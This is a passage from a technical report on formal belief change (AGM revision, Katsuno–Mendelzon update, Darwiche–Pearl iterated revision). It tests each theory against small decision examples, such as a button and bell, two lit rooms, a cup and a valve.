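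The obvious neutral way to rank worlds, without using the agent's evidence, is to count how many respects each differs in from what the agent believes. Schulte illustrates Grove's spheres with three objects that may or may not be on a table, and ranks worlds by how many objects have changed place. This works well for objects that don't affect each other, but it gives the wrong answer for the button. "Press, bell silent" differs from what the agent believes in one respect and "press, bell rings" in two, so counting favours worlds where acts have no effects.

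A more recent proposal has the same problem. Sink (2026), in *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision*, argues that the choice of which worlds count as nearer is arbitrary in practice, and suggests building worlds out of the perspectives of the agents in them, so that two worlds are nearer the more perspectives they share. If one person watches the button and another listens for the bell, a world with a press and no ring changes only the watcher's perspective, while a world with a press and a ring changes both, so the silent world is nearer by this measure. Sink designed the measure for announcements, where it may be sensible, but it does not account for the wire between the button and the bell.

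A modeller could build Grove's spheres from Lewis's similarity ranking instead of the agent's plausibility ranking. The button agent considers only one world possible, so its revisions would then match Lewis's counterfactuals exactly. I think this counts in favour of the formalism, because it can represent the right ordering. But the modeller would have to take that ordering from a theory of counterfactuals, which belief revision was supposed to provide.

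### Laws above particular facts

The obvious repair is to make laws more entrenched than particular facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this was close to Gärdenfors's original motive. He thought an agent that must give up some beliefs should generally keep its beliefs in natural laws, because they explain more than single facts do. But none of the five conditions refers to laws, so we have to add this preference.

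*Causality in concurrent systems* (2013) describes Nicholas Rescher's theory of counterfactuals, which gives lawful beliefs priority over factual ones. Suppose a certain rubber band were made of copper. We believe that the band doesn't conduct electricity and that copper things do, and we can't keep both beliefs. Rescher keeps the lawful belief about copper, so the band would conduct.

*Laws of Physics* (2023) gives a good reason to single out laws from other generalisations. It argues that a counterfactual such as "if this match had been struck, it would have lit" needs a law to support it, and that generality alone isn't enough. In the two-room example, "the lights match" is a pattern in what the agent believes about the rooms. If the agent ranked this pattern with the laws, it would again credit the robot with lighting room A.

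For the button the repair looks easy, since ranking the law above the silence should make the agent conclude that the bell would have rung. Surprisingly, this isn't sufficient. Rott gives a formal example in which an agent has to give up one of two beliefs, and a standard AGM revision keeps the less entrenched one. It fits the button exactly if we change the ranks as follows:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
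| No press, bell silent | 0 |
| No press, bell rings | 1 |
| Press, bell silent | 2 |
| Press, bell rings | 3 |

Suppose the agent now believes only weakly that the bell is silent, perhaps because visitors at the front door ring the same bell. The nearest world without silence has rank 1 and the nearest world that breaks the law has rank 2, so the law is more entrenched than the silence. Yet the nearest world where the agent presses is still silent, so revision drops the law. This happens because the entrenchment rule compares the law, "if I press, it rings", with "if I press, it is silent", not with "it is silent". "If I press, it is silent" follows from the silence and can be much more entrenched than the silence itself.

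The repair must therefore be stricter and place every world that obeys the laws closer than every world that breaks one. This ranks laws above anything that isn't a law or a consequence of laws. With this ordering, the button works no matter how well the agent heard the silence.

But a law usually connects several facts, and the ordering still has to determine which beliefs about them the agent gives up. Suppose the law is that the bell rings exactly when someone presses the button and the battery is charged. The agent believes the battery is charged, because someone changed it last year, and is certain that the bell is silent. If the button is pressed, the law allows either a charged battery and a ringing bell or a flat battery and a silent bell. The agent is surer that the bell is silent than that the battery is charged, so it gives up its belief about the battery when it revises. It concludes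 that the battery would have been flat if it had pressed the button, and pressing is again worth −1.

We could tell the agent to hold the battery fixed and let the bell vary, since pressing affects the bell but not the charge. That would give 9, but it uses causal knowledge that isn't in the law if we read the law as a sentence about which combinations of facts occur.

In other cases, keeping the law is the mistake. A barometer's needle points to "storm" when the air pressure is low, and low pressure brings storms. An agent that is sure it won't touch the needle considers what would happen if the needle pointed to "storm". If it would give up any particular fact before this regularity, it concludes that a storm would come. That inference is reasonable when reading the barometer but absurd when deciding whether to push the needle. A modeller can add "unless someone touches it" to the law,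 but must already know which regularities the act would break.

### Minimal change leaves the choice open

We may have given up on minimal change too early. If one revision in the button example changed the agent's beliefs less than the others, that might be a reason to prefer it, whatever the entrenchment ordering.

Schulte tests this idea with the Pareto principle from decision theory, which rules out an option if another is better in one respect and no worse in any. The beliefs an agent loses and the beliefs it adds both count toward the size of a change. One revision is a greater change than another if it loses everything the other loses, adds everything the other adds, and also loses or adds something more. A revision that accepts the input is Pareto-minimal if no other revision that accepts it is a smaller change in this sense.

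Schulte proves that a revision that accepts the input is Pareto-minimal exactly when it adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the input jointly imply, and changes nothing if the agent already believed the input. When the input is that the agent performs an act it has ruled out, the input contradicts the old beliefs. Together they imply every sentence, so the first condition excludes nothing, and the second does not apply because the agent did not already believe the input. Every logically closed set of beliefs that includes the input therefore counts as a minimal change. Rott found this result independently.

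The button example is small enough to count. If we treat logically equivalent sentences as one, two basic sentences yield sixteen sentences in all, and the agent believes eight of them. Supposing that it presses then has these costs:

| Conclusion about the bell | Beliefs lost | Beliefs added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rings | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| It stays silent | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| No opinion | 6 | 2 | 8 |

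The total number of beliefs lost and added is the same whether the agent concludes that the bell rings, concludes that it stays silent, or has no opinion. An agent with no opinion loses more beliefs and adds fewer. Concluding that the bell rings preserves the belief "if I press, it rings", while concluding that it stays silent preserves "if I press, it stays silent".

One might break the tie by caring more about losses, since Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson often describe their aim as avoiding unnecessary loss of information. Using a result that Alchourrón and Makinson proved in 1982, Schulte reports that an agent that must stay consistent and lose as little as possible ends up with an opinion about everything. Suppose the agent has no idea how a coin toss in another city will turn out. Because it believes it won't press the button, it believes both "if I press, heads" and "if I press,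 not heads". When it supposes that it does press, it has to give up one of these beliefs, but giving up both would lose more than necessary. So it keeps one, and under that supposition it is certain how the coin lands. A decision-maker can't use this, because pressing has nothing to do with the coin.

AGM avoids this result because it minimises losses only when the input is compatible with the agent's beliefs, not when it contradicts them. Schulte thinks there ought to be a principled reason for treating the two situations so differently.

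Belief bases work better because they avoid the conflict between losses and additions. In Schulte (2001), *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, the agent counts only changes to its basic beliefs, the ones it holds in their own right. A consistent Pareto-minimal revision removes only enough basic beliefs to accommodate the input and adds nothing else. Suppose the agent's basic beliefs are "I don't press", "the bell is silent" and "if I press, the bell rings". To accept "I press", it must drop the first belief, and it can keep either of the other two but not both. This rules out needless forgetting and random opinions about coins, and leaves exactly two minimal revisions. In one the bell rings and pressing is worth 9, and in the other the bell stays silent and pressing is worth −1.

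## Katsuno–Mendelzon update: changing each possible world separately

AGM revision led the agent to discard the world where both lights were off, and so to credit the robot wrongly with lighting room A. The agent could avoid this mistake by keeping that world and asking what the robot would do there. Belief update, another theory of belief change, works this way. It began in database research, where Arthur Keller and Marianne Winslett gave an early version in 1985, and Katsuno and Mendelzon supplied its standard postulates in 1991. They argue in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter in a volume edited by Gärdenfors, that no single set of postulates suits every application. In their view, revision is for new information about a static world, and update is for keeping up with a changing one. Their examples of update are an employee's 5% pay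 rise and the changes caused by a robot's actions.

### Eight postulates

Katsuno and Mendelzon assume finitely many basic sentences, so a single sentence k can express everything the agent believes. The sentence k ⋄ p expresses what the agent believes after updating by p. The sign ∨ means "or". A sentence is complete if it is true in exactly one possible world.

| Postulate | Formally | In plain words |
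|---|---|---|
| U1 | k ⋄ p implies p | The agent accepts the input. |
| U2 | If k implies p, then k ⋄ p is equivalent to k | An input the agent already believes changes nothing. |
| U3 | If k and p are consistent, so is k ⋄ p | The agent can accept any consistent input without contradicting itself. |
| U4 | Equivalent beliefs and equivalent inputs give equivalent results | Wording makes no difference. |
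| U5 | (k ⋄ p) ∧ q implies k ⋄ (p ∧ q) | Updating by two things at once yields nothing beyond updating by the first and simply adding the second. |
| U6 | If k ⋄ p implies q and k ⋄ q implies p, then k ⋄ p is equivalent to k ⋄ q | If each of two inputs brings the other with it, they have the same result. |
| U7 | If k is complete, (k ⋄ p) ∧ (k ⋄ q) implies k ⋄ (p ∨ q) | From a single starting world, any world that both p and q could lead to is one that "p or q" could lead to. |
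| U8 | (k₁ ∨ k₂) ⋄ p is equivalent to (k₁ ⋄ p) ∨ (k₂ ⋄ p) | An agent that is unsure between two situations updates each one separately and pools the results. |

Most of this resembles AGM, but Preservation is missing. The closest postulate is U2, which applies only when the agent already believes the input. The agent outside the two rooms has no belief about B's light, so U2 doesn't require it to keep believing that the lights match.

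U8 makes update work world by world. If the agent leaves open the worlds w₁ to wₙ, its beliefs amount to the sentence "w₁ or w₂ or … or wₙ", where each part describes one world completely. Applying U8 repeatedly gives

(w₁ ∨ … ∨ wₙ) ⋄ p = (w₁ ⋄ p) ∨ … ∨ (wₙ ⋄ p)

We can therefore update any set of beliefs once we know how to update each single world. By U3, each of these updates must leave at least one world open if p is consistent. So the agent has to find a successor for every world it started with, whereas in revision it can discard some of them.

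Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an operator satisfies U1 to U8 exactly when it comes from a family of orderings, one for each world. Each ordering ranks worlds by their closeness to its own world, which comes strictly first, though some worlds may be incomparable. To update by p, the agent goes from each world it considers possible to the nearest worlds where p is true, and then considers possible all the worlds it has reached. Grove's spheres, by contrast, use a single ordering around the whole belief set. Update is much closer to Stalnaker and Lewis, since the agent applies something like their selection function at every world it considers possible. The agent believes q after updating by p exactly when it already believes "if p were true, q would be true". Gösta Grahne built a logic around this link. Bonanno reports that it is Lewis's logic of counterfactuals with two added rules that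 connect it to update.

### Flipping as few variables as possible

Winslett's possible models approach (PMA) is a concrete update operator. *On updates with integrity constraints* (Herzig 2005) defines it using the distance between two worlds, which is the set of basic sentences on which they differ. From a world w, the agent moves to a world where the input is true, unless changing only some of the same sentences would also have made it true. Distances are compared by set inclusion rather than by size, so changing *b* alone is a smaller change than changing *a* and *b*, but changing *a* alone is neither smaller nor larger than changing *b* and some third sentence.

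For the robot that turns on B's light, the steps are as follows:

| World left open | Nearest world where B's light is on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | Both on | Nothing |
| Both off | Only B on | *b* |

The agent now considers "both on" and "only B on" possible, so it has no opinion about A's light, as the decision requires. If each starting world had a probability of 0.5 and its successor inherits that probability, the probability that A's light is on stays at 0.5 and the trip is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Update also correctly handles the robot that switches B's light off, saving 1. "Both on" becomes "only A on", "both off" stays as it is, and the act is worth 5 + 1 = 6. The same reasoning leaves Philippa undecided about the magazine.

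The PMA does worse with the button on the reception desk, for the same reason that counting differences did. Changing "the agent presses" is enough to make the input true, so the bell stays silent and pressing is worth −1, even if the button works. The PMA leaves A's light alone because it changes nothing that the input doesn't mention.

But U1 to U8 don't require this ordering. A different one could put "press, bell rings" nearest to the world where nobody presses. Lang follows Pavlos Peppas and colleagues in taking closeness here to depend on how the world works, not on what the agent finds plausible. One state may be closer than another because it is easier to reach. This avoids the problem entrenchment had with evidence, because how carefully the agent listened to the silence has no bearing on where a press would lead. Someone still has to supply the orderings, though, and U1 to U8 barely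 constrain them.

### Acts without feedback

Researchers who study reasoning about action separate the physical effects of an act from what the agent learns by performing it. Tossing a coin may change which side is up, and looking at it tells the agent which side that is. To predict the result of a purely physical act, one finds the states it could lead to from each state the agent considers possible, and collects them all. Lang points out that this definition is identical to U8. Updating by p is therefore the same as predicting the result of a particular feedback-free act, which he calls "make p true".

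He explains the act as an instruction to a robot. The agent tells the robot what the agent knows, then asks it to check how things really are and make p true by following certain rules. The robot never reports back. U2 adds the rule that the robot must leave the world alone if p is already true, and the PMA adds that it must not change more variables than necessary.

This suits decisions well, because an agent comparing acts has to evaluate them before performing any of them and so has no feedback to use. Lang also runs updates backward for planning, by finding the states from which making p true is certain to achieve a given goal. If the goal is to have A's light on and the act is lighting room B, those are the states where A's light is already on. An agent that works this out can see that lighting room B does nothing toward its goal.

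Update also gives the right answer for the dean who was considering putting Charles in charge of the math lab after either Alice or Bob had resigned. Lang interprets updating by "Bob is not head and Charles is" as demoting Bob and appointing Charles. The result leaves open whether Alice still has her post, so the dean can see the risk to the computer science lab.

### When the input is an observation

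Lang's office example shows an inference that update can't make. Someone believes that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, and that both tend to stay once they are in. She then sees Bob walk out. She can infer that Bob was the one inside, so Alice wasn't there and still isn't.

Update doesn't reach this conclusion. In the world where Alice is in and Bob is out, "Bob is out" is already true, so nothing changes. In the world where Bob is in, he leaves and the office is empty. So after the update, Bob is out and Alice may or may not be in. To conclude that the office is empty, the observer would have to discard the world where Alice was in, which U8 doesn't allow. Her update would have been correct if she had ordered a robot to remove Bob from the office in case he was there.

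The world did change in this example, so a changing world isn't enough to make update the right method. Update treats the observation that Bob was leaving as if it were the effect of an action. Revision made the opposite mistake when it treated the robot's effect on room B as an observation.

Friedman and Halpern reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer would have to assume for its beliefs to obey all eight postulates. In their model, the observer needs a finite language that distinguishes all the states of its surroundings. It must consider every sequence of states possible and, as in AGM, take its observations to carry no information beyond their truth. It must also prefer histories in which surprising events happen as late as possible.

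Friedman and Halpern illustrate the last assumption with a borrowed car. A woman parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but then she notices that the tank is no longer full. A sensible explanation is that her husband has a key and went for a drive. But then something surprising happened while she was indoors, whereas if the fuel vanished just before she looked, nothing surprising happened until the end. Updating therefore leads her to believe that the fuel has just disappeared without explanation. Friedman and Halpern conclude that update is safe only when each observation contains enough information to identify the change behind it.

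The preference for late surprises does little harm when an agent considers a single act, because an agent that is still comparing acts isn't explaining observations. The assumption that any state can follow any other is a more serious problem, because some acts are impossible in some states.

### Acts that no input describes

If updating is always "make p true", one can ask which acts have this form. Friedman and Halpern mention that other authors found the postulates problematic when read as rules for the act "achieve p". Lang gives an exact answer. Some Katsuno–Mendelzon operator and some input together express a purely physical act if and only if the act meets two conditions:

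- The agent can perform it in every state.
- Every state it can lead to is one that the act would leave unchanged if the agent performed it again.

Both conditions follow from the first three postulates. By U3, making p true always has a result. By U1, p is true in that result, so by U2 making p true again changes nothing. Conversely, any act that meets both conditions has the same results as updating by a sentence p that is true in exactly the states the act leaves unchanged. For this update, the ordering around each world puts that world first, then the states the act can lead to from it, then all other states.

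Flipping a switch fails the second condition. If a light is either on or off, four acts have a definite result in each state: leaving the light alone, turning it on, turning it off, and flipping it. The first three correspond to updating by a tautology, by "the light is on" and by "the light is off". Flipping doesn't correspond to any update, because repeated flips keep changing the light and never reach a state that flipping leaves unchanged. An agent that knows the light is off can replace "flip" with "turn on". An agent that doesn't know would need a different input for each world it considers possible, but update applies the same input to all of them.

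The limit affects ordinary decisions. Tossing a coin that already lies on the table fails the condition, because another toss could turn it over. Katsuno and Mendelzon's example of giving Joe a 5% rise also fails, because a second rise would increase his salary again. If a manager doesn't know what Joe earns, no sentence about his salary can be the input.

One way out is to give up U2. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, also object to U2 because it rules out states that give way to others by themselves. Without U2, flipping could count as an update by a tautology, with the flipped state placed nearest to each world. But then the input contains no information about the act, and only the orderings represent its effect.

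Adding dates also avoids this problem, as it did for revision. "The agent flips the switch at noon" can become true only once, so updating by it a second time rightly changes nothing. But the modeler must then choose an ordering in which the light differs before and after the flip in the nearest world with a flip. The PMA would instead choose a world where the agent flips the switch and the light stays as it was.

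### Revision as a kind of update

Update and revision give different results for the two rooms, but they have more in common than this suggests. Peppas and colleagues proved in 1996 that, for any fixed consistent belief set, every AGM revision of that set has an update operator that gives the same result for every input.

Update gives the same result as revision if the ordering around each open world is built from Grove's spheres: that world comes first, then the other open worlds, then all the rest in order of plausibility. If the input is true in some open worlds, those worlds stay where they are and the others move to them. If it is true in none, every open world moves to the most plausible worlds where it holds. In the two-room example, this ordering makes "both on" the nearest world to "both off" among those where B's light is on.

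Bonanno reaches the same conclusion in a different way. His models consist of a set of states, a relation that specifies which states the agent considers possible, and a selection function that picks out the closest states where a given sentence is true. After a change by p, the agent believes q exactly when q is true in all the closest p-states to every state it considers possible. He proves that models of this kind can represent every Katsuno–Mendelzon update and every AGM revision. Update and revision differ in the conditions they place on the selection function. For revision, closeness must satisfy Doxastic Priority, which ranks states the agent considers possible ahead of all others, and a companion principle for conjunctive inputs. Every model that meets the conditions for revision also meets those for a slightly strengthened form of update.

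So the postulates allow an update operator to make the mistake about the robot that update was supposed to prevent, but they don't allow the agent to make it only when it is unsure. Suppose the agent is certain that both lights are off and expects the robot to leave only B's light on. Then it hears that both might be on. Under revision, "both off" now leads to "both on", merely because the agent has started to consider "both on" possible. Update rules this out, because the successor of "both off" can't depend on which other worlds the agent considers possible. Peppas and colleagues can imitate revision for one belief set at a time, but U8 prevents a single update operator from imitating it for all belief sets.

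This seems to be the right constraint for choosing acts. What the robot does in a dark building depends on the building and the robot, not on the agent's doubts about whether the building is dark.

### Disjunctions

The postulates about combined inputs have drawn more criticism than U8. Herzig gives an example in which neither the butler nor the gardener committed a murder. If Sherlock Holmes supposes that the butler or the gardener did it, the PMA changes only one fact, so Holmes concludes that exactly one of them is guilty and can't consider that they did it together.

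Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues trace the fault to U5, so it isn't peculiar to the PMA. In the two-room example, suppose both lights start off and updating by "A's light is on or B's light is on" leaves it possible that both come on. By U5, any world in that result where A's light is on must also be in the result of updating by "A's light is on" alone. Lighting room A might then light room B as well. An operator that satisfies U5 must therefore either treat "or" as "one but not both" or let the robot affect a room it never enters.

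Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten existing update operators and found that most of them violate most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable, and that the problem with disjunctions is a further reason to reject two of them. After also testing how the operators handle general laws, they judged only two of the ten satisfactory. Lang concludes from their work that the uncontroversial postulates are U1, U3 and U8, and to a lesser extent U4. These postulates are enough to keep "both off" as a possibility when the agent considers sending the robot, so an agent can reject U5 and still handle the two-room example correctly.

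Some of the alternatives abandon minimal change. In the simplest, the agent forgets the values of all variables in the input, keeps the rest, and then adds the input. It can then suppose that both suspects are guilty, and lighting room B still has no effect on room A. These operators are also generally easier to compute. However, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues say they make the agent forget too much. An agent that knows A's light is on, and updates by "A's light is on or B's light is on", forgets what it knew about A, even though the input was already true.

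### Laws and side effects

Under the PMA, the bell stayed silent because nothing represented the wire. A natural repair is to list laws as constraints that every world must satisfy. According to Herzig, Katsuno and Mendelzon propose updating by the input and the constraints together. If the constraint is "if the agent presses, the bell rings", the update can only move to a world where the agent presses and the bell rings, so pressing is worth 9.

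This doesn't work when a law explains a fact that could also occur without it. In an example from the philosopher Pavel Tichý, a man always wears his hat in bad weather, and in fine weather he wears it or not at random. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing it. We can't say whether he would be wearing it if the weather had been fine. But fine weather with the hat on breaks no law and changes only one fact, so the agent concludes that he would.

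Herzig therefore recommends an update operation that Frank Veltman devised for his theory of counterfactuals. Veltman first finds a basis of each world, a smallest set of facts that, given the laws, implies all the others. In Tichý's example the basis is just the bad weather, from which the law implies that the man is wearing his hat. To suppose that the weather is fine, the agent removes from the basis whatever conflicts with this, adds the supposition and applies the laws. Nothing then implies that the man is wearing his hat, so the agent has no opinion about whether he is. When there are no laws, each world is its own basis and the method reduces to the PMA.

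Herzig also shows where Veltman's method fails, using a lamp example that Vladimir Lifschitz discussed and that goes back to Ginsberg. The lamp is on exactly when its two switches are in the same position. Both switches are up, so the lamp is on. If the agent moved the first switch down, the second would stay up and the lamp would go out. But any two of the three facts imply the third, so the world has three bases. Each leads to the same two outcomes: either the lamp goes out, or it stays on and the second switch moves down by itself. The PMA gives the same two outcomes when the law is added to its input, so with either method an agent that wants the room dark can't tell whether moving the switch would help.

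As with the bell and its battery, the law leaves out which facts depend on which, information that a causal graph records. In 2005 Herzig still considered this an open problem for logics of update. A modeler can solve it for the lamp with Winslett's refinement, which gives some variables priority over others. If keeping the switches unchanged takes priority over keeping the light unchanged, the second switch stays up and the lamp goes out. But to set these priorities, the modeler must already know which variables are switches and which are lights.

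### Orders that cannot be carried out

U3 requires every consistent input to be achievable from every world, which is often false. Friedman and Halpern give the example of an agent that thinks Mr. Bond may be dead and then sees him alive. Since nobody returns from the dead, the agent should drop the worlds where he had died, but doing so violates U8. Dropping worlds is sensible when the input is an observation, but when it is an act, dropping worlds leads to the earlier mistake about room A.

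Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, examine what an agent should do instead. They adapt an example from Eduardo Fermé and colleagues in which a robot receives an order to put a cup on the table and fill it. The agent considers three worlds possible: the cup is on the table, intact and full; on the floor, intact and empty; or on the floor, broken and empty. A broken cup can't hold anything and can't be mended.

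By U1 and U3, the broken cup must end up full on the table. Fermé and colleagues avoid this by giving each world a set of credible successors. If no credible successor satisfies the input, one version of their theory discards the starting world, and another leaves it unchanged. Aravanis and Koutras add a third option, in which the agent may replace the input with something weaker that follows from it, but only if the full input can't be reached from that world. For the broken cup, "on the table and full" becomes "on the table".

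Suppose the three worlds are equally likely, and that a full cup on the table is worth 9, an empty cup on the table is worth 3, and a cup on the floor is worth 0.

| Kind of update | What becomes of the broken cup | Value of giving the order |
|---|---|---|
| Katsuno–Mendelzon | It is on the table and full | 9 |
| Credibility-limited, discarding the world | The agent no longer considers it | 9 |
| Credibility-limited, keeping the world | It stays on the floor | 6 |
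| Selective | It is on the table and empty | 7 |

If the robot carries out as much of the order as it can, the correct value of giving the order is 7. Doing nothing has a value of 3, because the cup may already be full and on the table. If giving the order carries a penalty of 5, the agent should not give it, but under either of the first two methods it would. Discarding the world with the broken cup repeats the earlier mistake about the robot and the two lights. The agent becomes certain that the cup is intact merely by supposing that it gives an order.

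The selective method gives the right result for the cup because the modeler chose "on the table" as the weaker input. Aravanis and Koutras also define a stricter version, in which the replacement must keep as much of the original input as the starting world permits. This version still permits the replacement "The cup is on the table and full, or it is on the floor, broken and empty", which follows from the order and is achievable when the cup is broken. No stronger consequence of the order is achievable. A robot that acted on this replacement would leave the broken cup on the floor.

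## Iterated change: Darwiche–Pearl revision and sequences of acts

Most plans involve more than one act. To serve a drink, the robot has to put the cup on the table and then fill it. An agent evaluating this plan must suppose the first act, then suppose the second starting from the result. So the first supposition has to give the agent everything it needs to make the second.

After a revision, the AGM postulates fix the innermost of Grove's spheres, but as Booth and Meyer point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2006), they leave the rest of the ordering open. If the agent at the reception desk supposes that it presses the button and the bell rings, the postulates then let it order the worlds it has ruled out in any way, including an ordering on which opening a window would silence the bell.

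### Four postulates for the second step

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1994 and revised their theory in 1997. Let E be the agent's epistemic state, which consists of a belief set and an ordering that determines how the agent would revise that set. Then E ∗ p ∗ q is the state after the agent revises by p and then by q.

| Postulate | Formally | In plain words | Condition on the ordering |
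|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, the agent has the same beliefs in E ∗ p ∗ q as in E ∗ q | A later input that includes the earlier one makes it redundant. | Worlds where p is true keep their order. |
| C2 | If q implies ¬p, the agent has the same beliefs in E ∗ p ∗ q as in E ∗ q | A later input that contradicts the earlier one cancels it. | Worlds where p is false keep their order. |
| C3 | If the agent believes p in E ∗ q, it believes p in E ∗ p ∗ q | If q alone would bring p with it, accepting p first does not prevent this. | A p-world strictly ahead of a ¬p-world stays strictly ahead. |
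| C4 | If the agent does not believe ¬p in E ∗ q, it does not believe ¬p in E ∗ p ∗ q | No input helps to defeat itself. | A p-world at least level with a ¬p-world stays at least level. |

Darwiche and Pearl proved that, for any revision that obeys AGM, each postulate is equivalent to the condition beside it. Together, the conditions let the p-worlds move forward as a group relative to the other worlds, while the order within each group stays the same. None of the four conditions follows from the other three. The notes to a computer formalisation, *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, list a four-world counterexample for each.

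Of the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, only C2 rules out the revision Rott calls "amnesic", which keeps only the input when the input contradicts the old beliefs. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) shows that this revision satisfies AGM, C1, C3 and C4.

### From belief sets to epistemic states

In the 1994 version of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, revision took a belief set and an input and returned a belief set. A year later, Daniel Lehmann showed that one of the postulates contradicted AGM in that form. *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* (Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, 2008) identifies that postulate as C2.

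Two agents are enough to show the contradiction. The first believes that only A's light is on, and the second that only B's is. Both learn that the two lights are off, and then that exactly one is on. The second report contradicts the first, so by C2 each agent must believe what it would have believed if it had heard only the second report. That report is consistent with each agent's initial beliefs, so by Preservation the first agent must end up believing that A's light is on, and the second that B's is. But the agents had the same belief set after the first report and then received the same input, so if revision depends only on those two things, they must end up with the same beliefs.

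In 1997, Darwiche and Pearl solved this by revising epistemic states rather than belief sets. Two agents can then share a belief set but order possibilities differently, and only agents in the same epistemic state have to respond alike. The two agents above both believe that the lights are off, but one ranks "only A on" as next most plausible and the other "only B on". Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas instead kept belief sets and removed the contradiction by letting the revision function change as inputs arrive.

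Neither repair fully settles what an agent must retain from one step to the next. Booth and Meyer point out that Darwiche and Pearl's new version of Extensionality covers only one step, and they extend it to two. Without the extension, an agent could revise by p or by the equivalent "not not p", reach the same beliefs, and then respond differently to the next input. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl’s Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams 2019) proves that even an ordering of worlds is not enough, by constructing an agent that obeys all the postulates, returns to an earlier ordering, and then responds differently to the same input.

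The memory that C2 requires is sensible for reports about an unchanging world, but not for acts. If the report that both lights were off was wrong, the agent has no reason to abandon its earlier view about which one was on. If a robot instead turns both lights off and then turns exactly one on, their earlier state doesn't indicate which one it will choose. C2 still requires each agent to expect the light it originally believed was on to come back on.

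### Three ways to reorder the worlds

Many operators satisfy C1 to C4. Three of them differ in how far they move the worlds where the input p is true:

- Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed, moves only the most plausible p-worlds to the front and leaves everything else in place.
- Restrained revision, which Booth and Meyer introduced, does the same and also breaks ties among the remaining worlds in favour of p.
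- Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed, moves every p-world ahead of every ¬p-world.

Darwiche and Pearl have an example that separates them. Some people see a strange animal that looks like a bird. When it comes closer they see that it is red. An expert then examines it and finds that it is not a bird. If the observers had no view about colour to begin with, revising by "it is red" changes their ranks as follows:

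| World | Before | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird of another colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, not a bird | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither red nor a bird | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

After the expert's verdict, restrained and lexicographic revision leave the observers believing that the animal is red. Natural revision leaves them with no opinion about its colour, even though they saw the colour and the expert didn't mention it. If the expert had instead said that the animal can't be both red and a bird, the observers would have concluded that it is a bird of another colour under natural or restrained revision, and that it is a red animal of some other kind under lexicographic revision.

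Natural revision changes the ordering least, so it is the strongest candidate for minimal change. But whenever a new input contradicts the agent's current beliefs, natural revision discards the input just before it. Booth and Meyer, and independently Jin and Thielscher, rule out natural revision with an extra postulate, which requires the agent to keep p after revising by p and then q, unless revising by q alone would have led it to reject p. Restrained revision is the most conservative operator that satisfies this postulate, and lexicographic revision is the least conservative.

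Some examples favour restrained revision and others favour lexicographic revision. Booth and Meyer describe tourists who see that a distant creature is red. A local tells them that if it is red, it is a bird, and then they see that it isn't a bird. Under lexicographic revision, they keep the local's rule and conclude that the creature is not red. Under restrained revision, they still believe it is red. Darwiche and Pearl's example favours lexicographic revision. Someone believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then gets persuasive evidence against John and, later, against Mary. Under restrained revision, they conclude that John is innocent, while Darwiche and Pearl think they should conclude that both were involved.

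The choice of revision operator can greatly change the value an agent assigns to a plan. Suppose an agent is certain that both lights are off. It will earn 10 if both are on at the end, and sending the robot costs 1 per room, so lighting A and then B is worth 8. The agent ranks worlds by how many lights differ from what it believes, so "only A on" and "only B on" have rank 1 and "both on" has rank 2. Supposing that A's light is on moves "only A on" to the front. Natural and restrained revision leave the other three worlds in their old order, so the nearest world where B's light is on is still "only B on". The agent therefore concludes that lighting room B will darken room A, and values the plan at −2. Lexicographic revision also moves "both on" ahead of "only B on", so the agent values the plan at 8.

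Lexicographic revision is right here by luck. An agent could have the same ordering because it believes that the two rooms share one bulb. Lighting B would then darken A, and the correct value would be −2, but lexicographic revision would still give 8 because it keeps the earlier input whenever the two inputs are logically compatible. Booth and Meyer object that the agent's epistemic state then has no influence on whether the earlier input survives. The ordering also holds too little information, since the same ranks fit one bulb or two.

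Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, found a similar weakness in what natural revision, which they call minimal revision, can learn. Their smallest example of failure has three worlds, which here can be "only A on", "only B on" and "both on". An agent receives only true reports of the forms "A's light is on" and "B's light is on", over and over. If only A's light is on, no report will ever contradict "both on", so the agent can settle on the truth only if it ranked "only A on" ahead of "both on" from the start. The same goes for "only B on". But if both lights are on, an agent with that ordering switches between "only A on" and "only B on" as the reports come in and never arrives at "both on". An agent that discarded the worlds each report rules out would come to believe that both lights are on.

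Baccini and colleagues also show that the weakness has limits. With a suitable starting order, natural revision learns every problem in which each world has a finite set of observations that singles it out. It also learns every problem with finitely many worlds in which the agent can receive negative reports, such as "B's light is off". These results are encouraging for an inquirer, but they don't help with the plan to light both rooms, because the agent supposes each step once and receives no reports that could correct it.

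### The valve and the wet floor

In an example constructed for this report, a valve is closed and the floor under it is dry. An agent considers opening the valve for a minute to flush the pipe and then closing it again. Water will run onto the floor while the valve is open. Flushing the pipe is worth 2 and a wet floor is worth −5, so the plan is worth 2 − 5 = −3.

The agent knows what open valves do, so when it supposes that the valve is open, it concludes that the floor is wet. Next it supposes that the valve is closed. This contradicts the first supposition, so by C2 the agent must believe whatever it would have believed on supposing only that the valve is closed. It already believed that the valve was closed before making either supposition, so it returns to its original beliefs, including that the floor is dry, and values the plan at 2.

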